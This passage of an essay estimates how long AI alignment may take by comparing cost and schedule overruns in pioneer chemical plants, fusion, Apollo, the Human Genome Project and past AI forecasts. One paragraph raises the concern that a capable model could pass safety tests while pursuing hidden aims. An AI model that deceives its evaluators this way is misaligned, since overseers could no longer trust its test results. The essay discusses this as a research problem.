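The performance problems also took time to fix. Companies planned an average of about three and a half months for start-up, but it took seven. Most plants finished within four months, so a few very slow ones must have raised the average. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, concluded that innovative plants typically need four or five years to fix their basic performance problems.

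RAND didn't try to predict how late a project would be, but its data on how long each stage took are suggestive. Construction took between 4 and 53 months. Research and development, the stage that most resembles alignment work, took between 0 and 170 months (about fourteen years). That was by far the widest range of any stage, though much of it reflects differences between the plants.

### Have later projects followed the same pattern?

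RAND soon published Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983), which explains how to use its equations on new plants. Analysts have since used the method to adjust cost estimates for renewable jet fuel, but those adjustments don't test the equations. A test would need early estimates and final costs for a new set of plants, scored on the same scales.

The closest thing to one comes from Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consulting firm that Merrow runs. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on nearly 1,300 large industrial projects with some new technology. About half only combined proven steps in a new way, and the rest had at least one new step. Each new step added an average of 3.1% to the cost overrun. This is much smaller than the RAND figures, partly because IPA measures overruns from the estimate on which a company authorised the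 full budget. By then, companies have normally done the planning that the second plant above lacked.

IPA's data support RAND's finding that novelty and poor planning each increase the other's effect on cost growth. On a standard project, improving the planning by one point on IPA's scale reduces cost growth by about 3%. On a project with five new steps, the same improvement reduces it by 9%.

The much larger IPA sample also corrects one of RAND's results. In RAND's 1981 sample, combining proven steps for the first time had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for other factors. In the IPA sample, each new combination added 2.7% to the overrun and half a month to start-up, and reduced the plant's output in the second half of its first year by 4.7% of design capacity. Merrow reports that project teams often don't regard such combinations as new technology.

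Companies still budget too little for the risks of new technology. Each new step raises the overrun by 3.1% but the contingency, the reserve for unforeseen costs, by only 0.3%. Merrow blames the politics of setting budgets, since estimators know that new technology is risky. IPA sells advice on these problems, and outsiders can't check its figures because it keeps its project data private. But its results point in the same direction as those from 1981 and cover many more projects.

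New technology had no apparent effect on whether projects ran late, which seems to contradict the pattern. Merrow explains that companies often treat projects with new technology as urgent and pay extra for speed. Nearly half of the significantly innovative projects had permission to pay extra, compared with about 30% of all projects. The measure of delay also leaves out most of the research that comes before a project. A pilot plant, a small version of the whole process, took an average of 29 months from early planning to the end of start-up, and 30% of pilot plants then failed to provide the essential data.

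Teams that estimate the cost of newer energy technologies have the same gaps in knowledge. IPA (2023) reviewed more than 50 low-carbon projects, including wind farms, biofuel plants and carbon capture. When the projects entered the stage where teams decide what to build, 93% had a cost estimate, but only 63% had a good one. About 20% had not settled the scope of the main plant after their first formal review. Fusion is a more extreme case. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) found no published cost estimates for the first plants of two main types, so it adapted figures from a third type.

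### What carries over to alignment

Merrow and colleagues warned against assuming that their coefficients would hold for other plants. They advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects, and said that the uncertainty grows the further a plant is from the sample's averages. The coefficients may not transfer even between chemical companies, and they don't transfer to AI, because alignment has no building site or process impurities to score.

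Estimates tend to fall further short the less planners know when they make them. This more general finding is more likely to carry over to AI alignment, and the evidence for it isn't limited to chemical plants. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) had already found, in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, that innovation and poor project definition were among the main sources of error in estimates for weapons programmes and large public works. The US Government Accountability Office also blamed cost growth in weapons on using technologies too early, according to training slides from ICEAA (2017), an association of cost estimators.

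By this standard, any estimate of how much work alignment will take is very early, because alignment methods are unproven and people still dispute the goal. Such an estimate should have a large upward correction and a very wide range, even if careful, honest people made it.

One reasonable objection to the upward correction is that alignment researchers can still change their approach, so a surprise could save them work. The companies in the RAND study had mostly chosen a process and were trying to make it work, so surprises meant extra equipment. The RAND sample can't show how often surprises save work. Like the software data, it leaves out abandoned projects, whether a company dropped them for a better idea or because they never worked.

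RAND counted a technology as new until someone had used it commercially, even if it had worked on a small scale. Merrow describes a plastics recycling company that got good results testing its process on simulated waste and started building the full plant. Real waste turned out to contain cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and the process couldn't handle one of the contaminants. The company had to stop and build the pilot plant it had skipped. Tests of alignment methods on today's models, in situations designed by researchers, can miss problems in the same way.

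Merrow and colleagues also concluded from the RAND results that ordinary estimates unduly favour the least developed technologies, because their problems haven't appeared yet. Likewise, a new alignment proposal may have fewer known difficulties than a method people have studied for years only because few people have tried the new one. Before treating the new proposal as easier, a research director should ask how much work has gone into finding its faults.

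## Why did fusion slip for decades while Apollo and the Human Genome Project met their dates?

People who choose a past project by how it ended will arrive at the forecast they started with. For example, someone who expects alignment to run late can cite fusion power, which a leading physicist in 1955 said was twenty years away and which still supplies no electricity, while someone more hopeful can cite Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon by President Kennedy's deadline, or the Human Genome Project, which finished early.

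Looking only at late projects also makes it hard to learn why they were late. A trait helps predict delay only if it is more common among late projects than among punctual ones. Suppose eight of ten notorious overruns relied on unproven science. If eight of ten punctual projects did too, that reliance wouldn't explain the overruns.

The detailed records of fusion, Apollo and the Human Genome Project show what their planners knew at the start and what went differently afterwards. Three cases are too few to show how often large projects run late. The software and chemical plant records are better for that, although they leave out unfinished efforts such as fusion.

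### Seventy years of fusion forecasts

In fusion, light atomic nuclei merge and release energy, as they do in the Sun. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at very high temperatures, which turn the fuel into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most projects try to hold the plasma in a magnetic field, often inside a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel.

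Homi Bhabha, president of a 1955 conference in Geneva, predicted there that people would harness fusion within 20 years. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, thought nobody could forecast a date, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*. Cockcroft later told Time magazine that fusion power would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. Even the upper end of that range has now passed.

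More forecasts followed. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that predicted about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* cites a 1968 headline promising fusion power within 30 years. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, quotes a 2006 claim that fusion electricity could reach the grid within 30 years. The table also lists two American targets from 1976 and 1990.

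| Year of forecast | Forecast | Years allowed | Years elapsed by 2026 | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Fusion power by 1975 | 20 | 71 | 3.6 |
| 1960 | About 250 European plants by 1980 | 20 | 66 | 3.3 |
| 1968 | Fusion power by 1998 | 30 | 58 | 1.9 |
| 1976 | US demonstration plant in 1998 | 22 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 1990 | US demonstration plant by 2025 | 35 | 36 | 1.0 |
| 2006 | Electricity on the grid by 2036 | 30 | 20 | Not yet due |

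These ratios are minimums because nobody has built the plants. The later forecasts look better mostly because less time has passed since they were made.

After 60 years in the field, Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* that the predicted wait for a reactor grew from ten years when the research was ten years old to 20 years when it was 20 years old. In the old joke, the wait is always 30 years. Takeda (2023) found that pessimism peaked in the 2000s. In 2006, published forecasts put a demonstration of fusion power 29.2 years away on average.

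Forecasters have since become more hopeful. Takeda, who works for a fusion company as well as a university, told Gizmodo that the expected wait for fusion had fallen from 28.3 years to 17.8 over two decades. Because the wait shrank by only 10.5 years in that time, the expected date still moved about nine and a half years later. If the wait kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in about 34 years, nearly twice as long as forecasters now expect.

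### A plan with five dates

In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a more careful forecast, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Politicians would decide the programme's budget, so the plan set out five levels of funding and what the programme could achieve at each.

| Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
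| Level research budget | Might never happen | Not given |
| Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate programme would have cost more than the accelerated one, because its operating costs would have continued for more years. Only the fastest programme would have carried a large premium.

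The dates also depended on experimental results. With aggressive funding, the planners expected a tokamak plant in 1998, or in 1995 if the physics went well and 2005 if it was disappointing. If the results were poor, they would reconsider, and they gave no date.

Congress adopted the goal in a 1980 act that called for a $20 billion, 20-year effort. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), the energy crisis then ended, the government never implemented the act, and funding fell through much of the 1980s and 1990s. By 1997, the budget was $225 million. ERDA's moderate programme, its second slowest, had called for $582 million that year in 1978 dollars. Prices had more than doubled since 1978, so fusion received less than a fifth of what that programme needed. The United States had in effect chosen the slowest programme, which ERDA had warned might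 never produce a power plant.

### Ignition, ITER and the companies

The best-known recent success came from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. In December 2022, its researchers got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it. They had repeated this seven times by 2025, according to Mechanical Engineering's *Fusion Time*.

NIF is still very far from being a power plant. In the 2022 shot, the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (Rafelski and Steinmetz, 2026) explains that a laser plant would have to fire more than once a second, and no laser of that energy can yet do so. The fuel pellets would also have to be cheap.

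Fuel is also a problem for both tokamaks and lasers. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature. A plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of it a year, while licensed laboratories typically store 10 to 100 grams. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the reaction with lithium, which turns into tritium when fusion neutrons hit it. The same neutrons carry 80% of the plant's energy, which the surrounding structure has to capture. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour other kinds of fusion, think this will be harder than scaling up today's machines.

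The largest fusion project is ITER, an international tokamak in France that grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. When its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and first plasma in 2016. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) gave the expected date as 2025. The schedule now extends to 2039. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone would cost €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than the previous estimate, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. The overrun is clearly very large, although inflation explains some of the rise since 2006 and the 2006 and 2025 figures may not cover the same work.

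ITER's assembly is now going well. In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). But managers drew up the current schedule after missing earlier ones, and ITER is at least ten years behind its 2006 plan.

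Even if ITER works perfectly, it will not be a useful power station. Its designers hope for 500 megawatts of fusion power, which could produce around 170 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of about a third. Heating the plasma would use up to 150 megawatts of that electricity, leaving as little as 20 for everything else.

Private companies have promised faster results, and several of their dates have passed. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists some of them. Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a small prototype in five years. Tri Alpha, now TAE, expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Helion expected to break even by 2017. Rafelski and Steinmetz report that, as of September 2026, no magnetic machine had produced more fusion energy than it took to heat its plasma. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission set out a plan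 to have regulations and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034, but gave no date for generating electricity.

### Physics, money or a moving target

Fusion's delay has at least three possible explanations: researchers didn't understand the physics, governments didn't pay for the work, or the definition of success kept changing.

The physics was harder than people expected. Researchers in the 1950s knew the laws of electromagnetism but not how a hot plasma would behave in a magnetic field. The plasma escaped much more easily than they had hoped, and they had to develop a new branch of physics to understand why. The forecasts of 1955 and 1960 had both failed by 1980, before the deep cuts in American funding, so the cuts can't explain those failures. In 1979, government auditors at the GAO said it was still too early to assume researchers had identified all the problems.

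NIF offers a rough test of whether more money would have been enough to keep fusion on schedule. It cost billions of dollars, and the military programme that paid for it fared considerably better in the budget than magnetic fusion did. In 2004, when NIF was under construction, Dean wrote that the goal was to ignite a pellet around 2010. Ignition took 18 years from then instead of six, a schedule ratio of 3.0. NIF's main purpose was weapons research, so the comparison is imperfect, but a well-funded fusion project still ran very late.

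The case for blaming money is much stronger after 1980, because the cuts followed the end of the energy crisis and not a failed experiment. The Department of Energy (1985) attributed its change of priorities to new energy and economic circumstances. The United States built no major tokamak to follow the one it had begun in the 1970s. Dean thinks that a machine planned for the early 1990s would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if Congress had paid for it, though he is not a neutral witness, since he chaired the group behind the 1976 plan. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* goes further and argues that $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by 2000. The budgets show only that nobody tried the 1976 plan, which might have failed even with full funding.

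Fusion's record is harder to judge because "success" has variously meant breaking even, ignition, a demonstration plant or commercial power, which can be decades apart. Forecasters in 2001 thought commercial fusion was 53 years away, but those in 2006 expected a much shorter wait for a demonstration. Dean wrote that three large tokamaks had come close to breaking even, while Rafelski and Steinmetz put the record output at 63% of the heating power. In 1996, American officials turned fusion from an energy programme with a target date into a science programme. These changes make some forecasts hard to score, but they can't explain the lack of fusion power plants, since none exists under any definition.

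Fusion's delay before 1980 was probably due mostly to unknown physics, and the delay since then to both unknown physics and a lack of money. The two causes are hard to separate because researchers learn the physics by building expensive machines, so with less money they also took longer to learn it.

### Apollo kept its public date

When Kennedy committed the United States in spring 1961 to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, the country had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, as NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes. But in February, a NASA group under George Low had reported that a landing would need no inventions or breakthroughs and could happen between 1968 and 1971. Seamans, who was NASA's general manager at the time, calls the group's findings "remarkably prescient" in *Project Apollo* (2005). He also records that the F-1 and J-2 engines, which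 later powered the Saturn V Moon rocket, were in development before Kennedy took office. The engines built on many person-years of earlier work on missiles.

Apollo eventually cost $25.8 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Whether this was an overrun depends on which estimate it is compared with, because the early figures grew, according to an account quoted in The Strategist.

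| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1958 | $1.5 billion | 17 |
| NASA's cost estimators, 1961 | About $7 billion | 3.7 |
| NASA management, 1961 | $10–12 billion | 2.2–2.6 |
| James Webb, head of NASA, 1961 | $20 billion | 1.3 |

Webb doubted NASA's ability to predict costs, so within hours he raised the engineers' figure to $20 billion. His colleagues were "aghast". He consulted no reference class, and his estimate was by far the closest. The remaining 30% overrun includes inflation and the missions that followed the first landing. Apollo was a modest overrun by Webb's estimate but one of the worst by the engineers'.

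The schedule had a similar margin. In October 1962, NASA thought the first landing could come as early as the second half of 1967. It came in July 1969, so the work took about a third longer than the roughly five years in that schedule. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline because he had allowed more time than the engineers' plan required.

Apollo only narrowly met its date. In 1963, a new manager, George Mueller, reviewed the programme and found that at its current pace the landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V test flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two. He also had engineers test all of the rocket's stages together instead of adding them one flight at a time. In January 1967, a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts and delayed the programme by more than a year. NASA could redesign the spacecraft and continue, but this may not be possible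 after a failure with the most capable AI systems.

Money helped Apollo meet its deadline, but only up to a point. In March 1961, NASA told Kennedy that extra funding could bring a Moon landing forward from 1973 to 1970. At its peak, Apollo took 32% of the federal research and development budget. But the last part to be ready was the lunar module, which carried the astronauts down to the surface. NASA's historians think no increase in funding would have delivered it sooner, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve.

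Artemis, the current US programme to return people to the Moon, gives some idea of how having less money affects such a project. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that the United States spent $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to Apollo's first landing and will have spent about $105 billion on Artemis by its first landing. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's decision. Artemis began in 2017 and had not landed anyone by March 2026, although engineers already knew that a landing was possible.

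NASA also saved time by changing how it planned to reach the Moon. Low's group had estimated that flying directly to the surface would require a new, larger rocket and take one to two years longer than joining spacecraft in orbit. NASA favoured the direct route until an engineer, John Houbolt, persuaded it to send a small lander down from lunar orbit. New ideas can therefore shorten a project, which was hard to see in the records of chemical plants.

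### The genome project improved its tools

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its leaders told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by the American institute that led the work, says the project finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion. That is a cost ratio of 0.9 and a schedule ratio of about 0.83. The institute's later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, however, says that precise accounting was difficult across so many countries and that most people accept a figure of roughly $3 billion.

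The Human Genome Project's success also depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome and had fewer than 400 gaps. The project defined a finished sequence as one with less than one error in 10,000 letters, and allowed gaps where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. A different consortium filled the last gaps in March 2022. If the goal had been every letter, the work would have taken about 31 years instead of the planned 15, a schedule ratio of 2.1.

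Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that planned the Human Genome Project in 1988, recalled that its members had not been sure even 99.9% accuracy was possible. The sequence finished in 2003 reached 99.99%, so the project's leaders had not met their date simply by lowering their standards. Researchers had most of what they wanted by then. The missing regions, which took another 19 years to sequence, seemed to contain very few genes.

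The Human Genome Project finished early partly because its leaders invested in better technology. They kept the basic method of reading DNA, Sanger sequencing, but steadily improved it until it was much faster. As a result, most of the output came late. Researchers finished their first human chromosome in 1999, nine years after the start. By June 2000 they had finished only about a quarter of the gene-containing sequence, but less than three years later they had finished 99% of it. Anyone extrapolating from the early pace would have predicted a very long delay.

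Forecasters also underestimated progress in solar power. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that annual installations would level off, but they kept growing as panels became cheaper.

### How alignment compares

The clearest difference between fusion and the other two projects is how much researchers knew at the start. Apollo's engineers had working rockets, and geneticists could already read short pieces of DNA. Fusion researchers had no machine that could hold a hot plasma long enough, and didn't know what such a machine would look like.

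Not all alignment researchers would say, as Low's group did, that no breakthroughs are needed. Some expect ordinary engineering to be enough and see a large project with a long list of known tasks, while others expect alignment to need decades of basic science, which would put the field roughly where fusion was in 1955. Alignment does resemble early fusion research, when physicists knew the equations for charged particles but couldn't predict how a plasma would behave. Developers know exactly how their training algorithms adjust a model, but OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee that a reward for playfulness would lead to a model that kept mentioning goblins.

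A forecast for alignment depends heavily on who is right about this. A ten-year plan would take about eight years at the genome project's ratio of actual to planned time, thirteen to fourteen at the ratio for Apollo's 1962 schedule, and more than 35 at the ratio for the 1955 fusion forecast. Averaging these gives a date that none of the cases supports. It is more useful to estimate how likely alignment is to still lack some basic piece of knowledge, and to plan for both possibilities.

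A testable goal seems to help, but it isn't enough. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back, and geneticists could count errors and gaps. It is just as easy to tell whether a fusion plant is supplying electricity, yet fusion was still late. The clear goal did stop anyone from claiming success too soon. Alignment is harder to test than any of these. Some researchers hope to turn it into a set of measurable targets by testing how models behave and examining what happens inside them. Others object that a capable model could pass the tests while pursuing aims of its own. The genome project set aside the regions it couldn't read until technology improved, and the gaps did no harm in the meantime. Alignment researchers can't settle their dispute by choosing a similarly convenient standard, because a flaw that the tests can't detect might do harm.

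Money is probably a smaller obstacle for alignment than it was for fusion. Leading AI developers already spend enormous sums on their models and could quickly move some of that to alignment, but because they compete with each other, they may not do so. Fusion lost its funding when the energy crisis passed, and support for alignment could similarly rise and fall with public alarm. Researchers who think alignment mainly lacks staff and experiments expect more money to bring a solution much closer, while those who think it lacks a key idea expect it to be more like the lunar module, whose development more money could not speed up.

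Alignment's tools are improving, as the genome project's did, and AI models can already do some of the research. This is the best reason to hope that alignment will go faster than its early pace suggests. However, the human genome didn't get harder to sequence as the machines improved. In alignment, the advances that give researchers better tools also produce the more capable systems they must align. Better tools will shorten the remaining work only if they improve faster than the problem grows.

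## What do seventy years of AI forecasts show?

Alignment is a branch of AI research, so the closest record of promises and results is AI's own. That record begins in 1955, the year a physicist promised fusion power within two decades, and for a long time AI researchers, like fusion researchers, expected too much too soon. In the 2020s the error has mostly been the opposite, with AI systems passing many tests earlier than forecasters expected. Either period could serve as a reference class for how long alignment will take, but the two would move the estimate in opposite directions.

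### Four early programmes

A few early forecasts included a scope, a staff or a deadline, so we can judge them much as we would the plan for a power station.

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They planned for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College, less than two person-years in total, looking for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, although the plan is famous for its optimism.

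The 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop didn't produce the significant advance its proposal had predicted. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), John McCarthy recalls asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and receiving $7,500, some of which he thinks the organizers never spent. Some of the people they invited didn't come, and almost all the others stayed only briefly. There was no real joint work, and nobody wrote a report. McCarthy calls the direct scientific result "meager", although the meeting gave the field its name and led to a program that could prove geometry theorems by 1959.

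Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose team had brought one of the few working programs to Dartmouth, went much further. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and the two men published in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". The forecast covered a whole field, so it had no budget. The evidence was a handful of programs, of which one found mathematical proofs, one could tell the letter O from the letter A, one played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess.

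Chess gives the clearest result. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after Simon and Newell published their prediction. Dividing 39 by the predicted 10 years gives a schedule ratio of 3.9, close to the 3.6 that the 1955 fusion forecast has reached so far. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's book chapter on Simon, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained about this vagueness in 1958, calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the words meant.

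At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the plan was much more detailed. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, divided "a significant part of a visual system" into pieces and assigned them to eleven named people. Their programs were to pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background in July. In August they were to move on to objects such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a system that could name the objects it saw. Computer vision took far longer than a summer. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, dated December 1970, Minsky and Papert (1970) were still asking the US Department of Defense to fund "The Vision Project". One of the 1966 programmers later said that *Summer Vision Programs*, the documentation for that summer's work, was of no technical interest.

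Japan's Fifth Generation programme began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that could converse with people. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million on it over a decade, with industry at least matching that sum, and to involve several hundred top scientists. The machine that the programme showed in the United States in 1989 did not talk. Its largest version had 64 processors, against the 1,000 first announced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). By then the managers had changed the main goal to parallel processing, in which many processors share a task, and they said that progress toward it was very satisfactory.

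A database of overruns would record the Fifth Generation project as a success. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The cost ratio is about 0.9 in dollars, and lower in yen because the yen had risen sharply in the meantime. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) found that the computers ran at about the planned speed and that the ten-year programme was continuing into its eleventh year, a schedule ratio of about 1.1. But nobody put its applications to regular use, and the computer manufacturers lost interest. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, conceded in 1992 that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (New York Times, reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

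### Easy demonstrations

These plans had a common weakness. Their makers had programs that did something impressive, and they took this as evidence about the whole problem.

In *AI prediction case study 1*, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues reconstruct why the Dartmouth plan looked reasonable in 1955. Computers could already do mathematics that took people years of training, so understanding English, which every child learns, seemed unlikely to be much harder. Researchers now call the pattern behind this mistake Moravec's paradox, which is that perception and movement take a computer far more computation than abstract reasoning does. The early successes had come on the easier problems, but nobody could tell that from the successes alone. The MIT plan has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it allowed about a month to get from plain bricks to printed cigarette packets.

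Armstrong and his colleagues also point out that the Dartmouth organisers were using a kind of outside view. The organisers had spent their careers turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and AI looked like another such problem, so they put it in the wrong reference class.

Early forecasters may also have misjudged the main obstacle. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers held the field back more than the computers' limited capacity did. The IBM 701, one of the leading computers of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1958. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 judged that, of five inputs, the falling cost of computing had contributed most to the previous decade's progress, though they thought all five had mattered.

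The Fifth Generation programme failed partly because its managers committed in 1982 to special hardware and logic programming, and the computer industry then moved in a different direction. They had also never said exactly what a finished system should be able to do. McCarthy objected in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that the plan's central term was vague and committed nobody to any specific performance.

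### Always about twenty years away

Writers remember these four cases partly because they went badly, so the cases can't show how AI forecasts usually turn out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) addresses that question with a larger collection of forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the date with a 50% chance of AI by then if the forecaster gave probabilities.

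The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

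People still quote the study for its finding that experts did no better than amateurs, which was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the two had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they had taken it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

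| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The cluster remains after the correction, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on human-level AI or to write about the future. They may be better informed, or they may have chosen that work because they were already optimistic. The data can't show which explanation is right because there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against.

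The collection also exaggerates how optimistic researchers used to be. It contains only six predictions from before 1980, all giving fairly early dates for AI. Respondents to a larger survey from the period were not especially optimistic, according to *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked. People who expect AI soon are more likely to announce it. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, also by AI Impacts, estimates that such biases make the typical published date less than ten years too early. So Simon and Newell's ratio of 3.9 is a fair measure of one confident forecast, but probably too harsh a measure of what most of their colleagues believed.

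Armstrong and Sotala suggest that experience helps so little in forecasting AI because forecasters do reasonably well when a task needs a lot of routine work, but badly when it needs a new idea. People working on a famous mathematical conjecture at least know what they are trying to prove. People forecasting human-level AI didn't know which ideas were missing, and they couldn't learn from feedback because no forecast of its arrival had yet come true.

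### The error reverses

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. FRI also reports, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Language models did significantly better than expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

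*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The same question had produced a date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so nearly all of the change came in a single year.

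This shift shows that researchers changed their minds, but the new date could still be wrong. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The forecast date was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, though the two should be almost the same thing. Only 15% of the people contacted took part.

On one of the survey's narrower questions, respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these about three years later, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is a schedule ratio of about 0.11. The respondents put the chance of a solution within 27 years at 50%, so one early arrival doesn't prove their forecast unreasonable. But someone in 2023 who had multiplied the forecast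 by the ratio from computer chess would have expected to wait 105 years.

People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish.

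| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
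| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were right or fairly close on every test except Cybench, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Their task was easier than the table suggests, because a new OpenAI model soon raised the starting score to 24% on the mathematics test and 71.7% on the software-fixing test. Their largest miss was on revenue, which even these enthusiasts forecast at only about half the actual figure.

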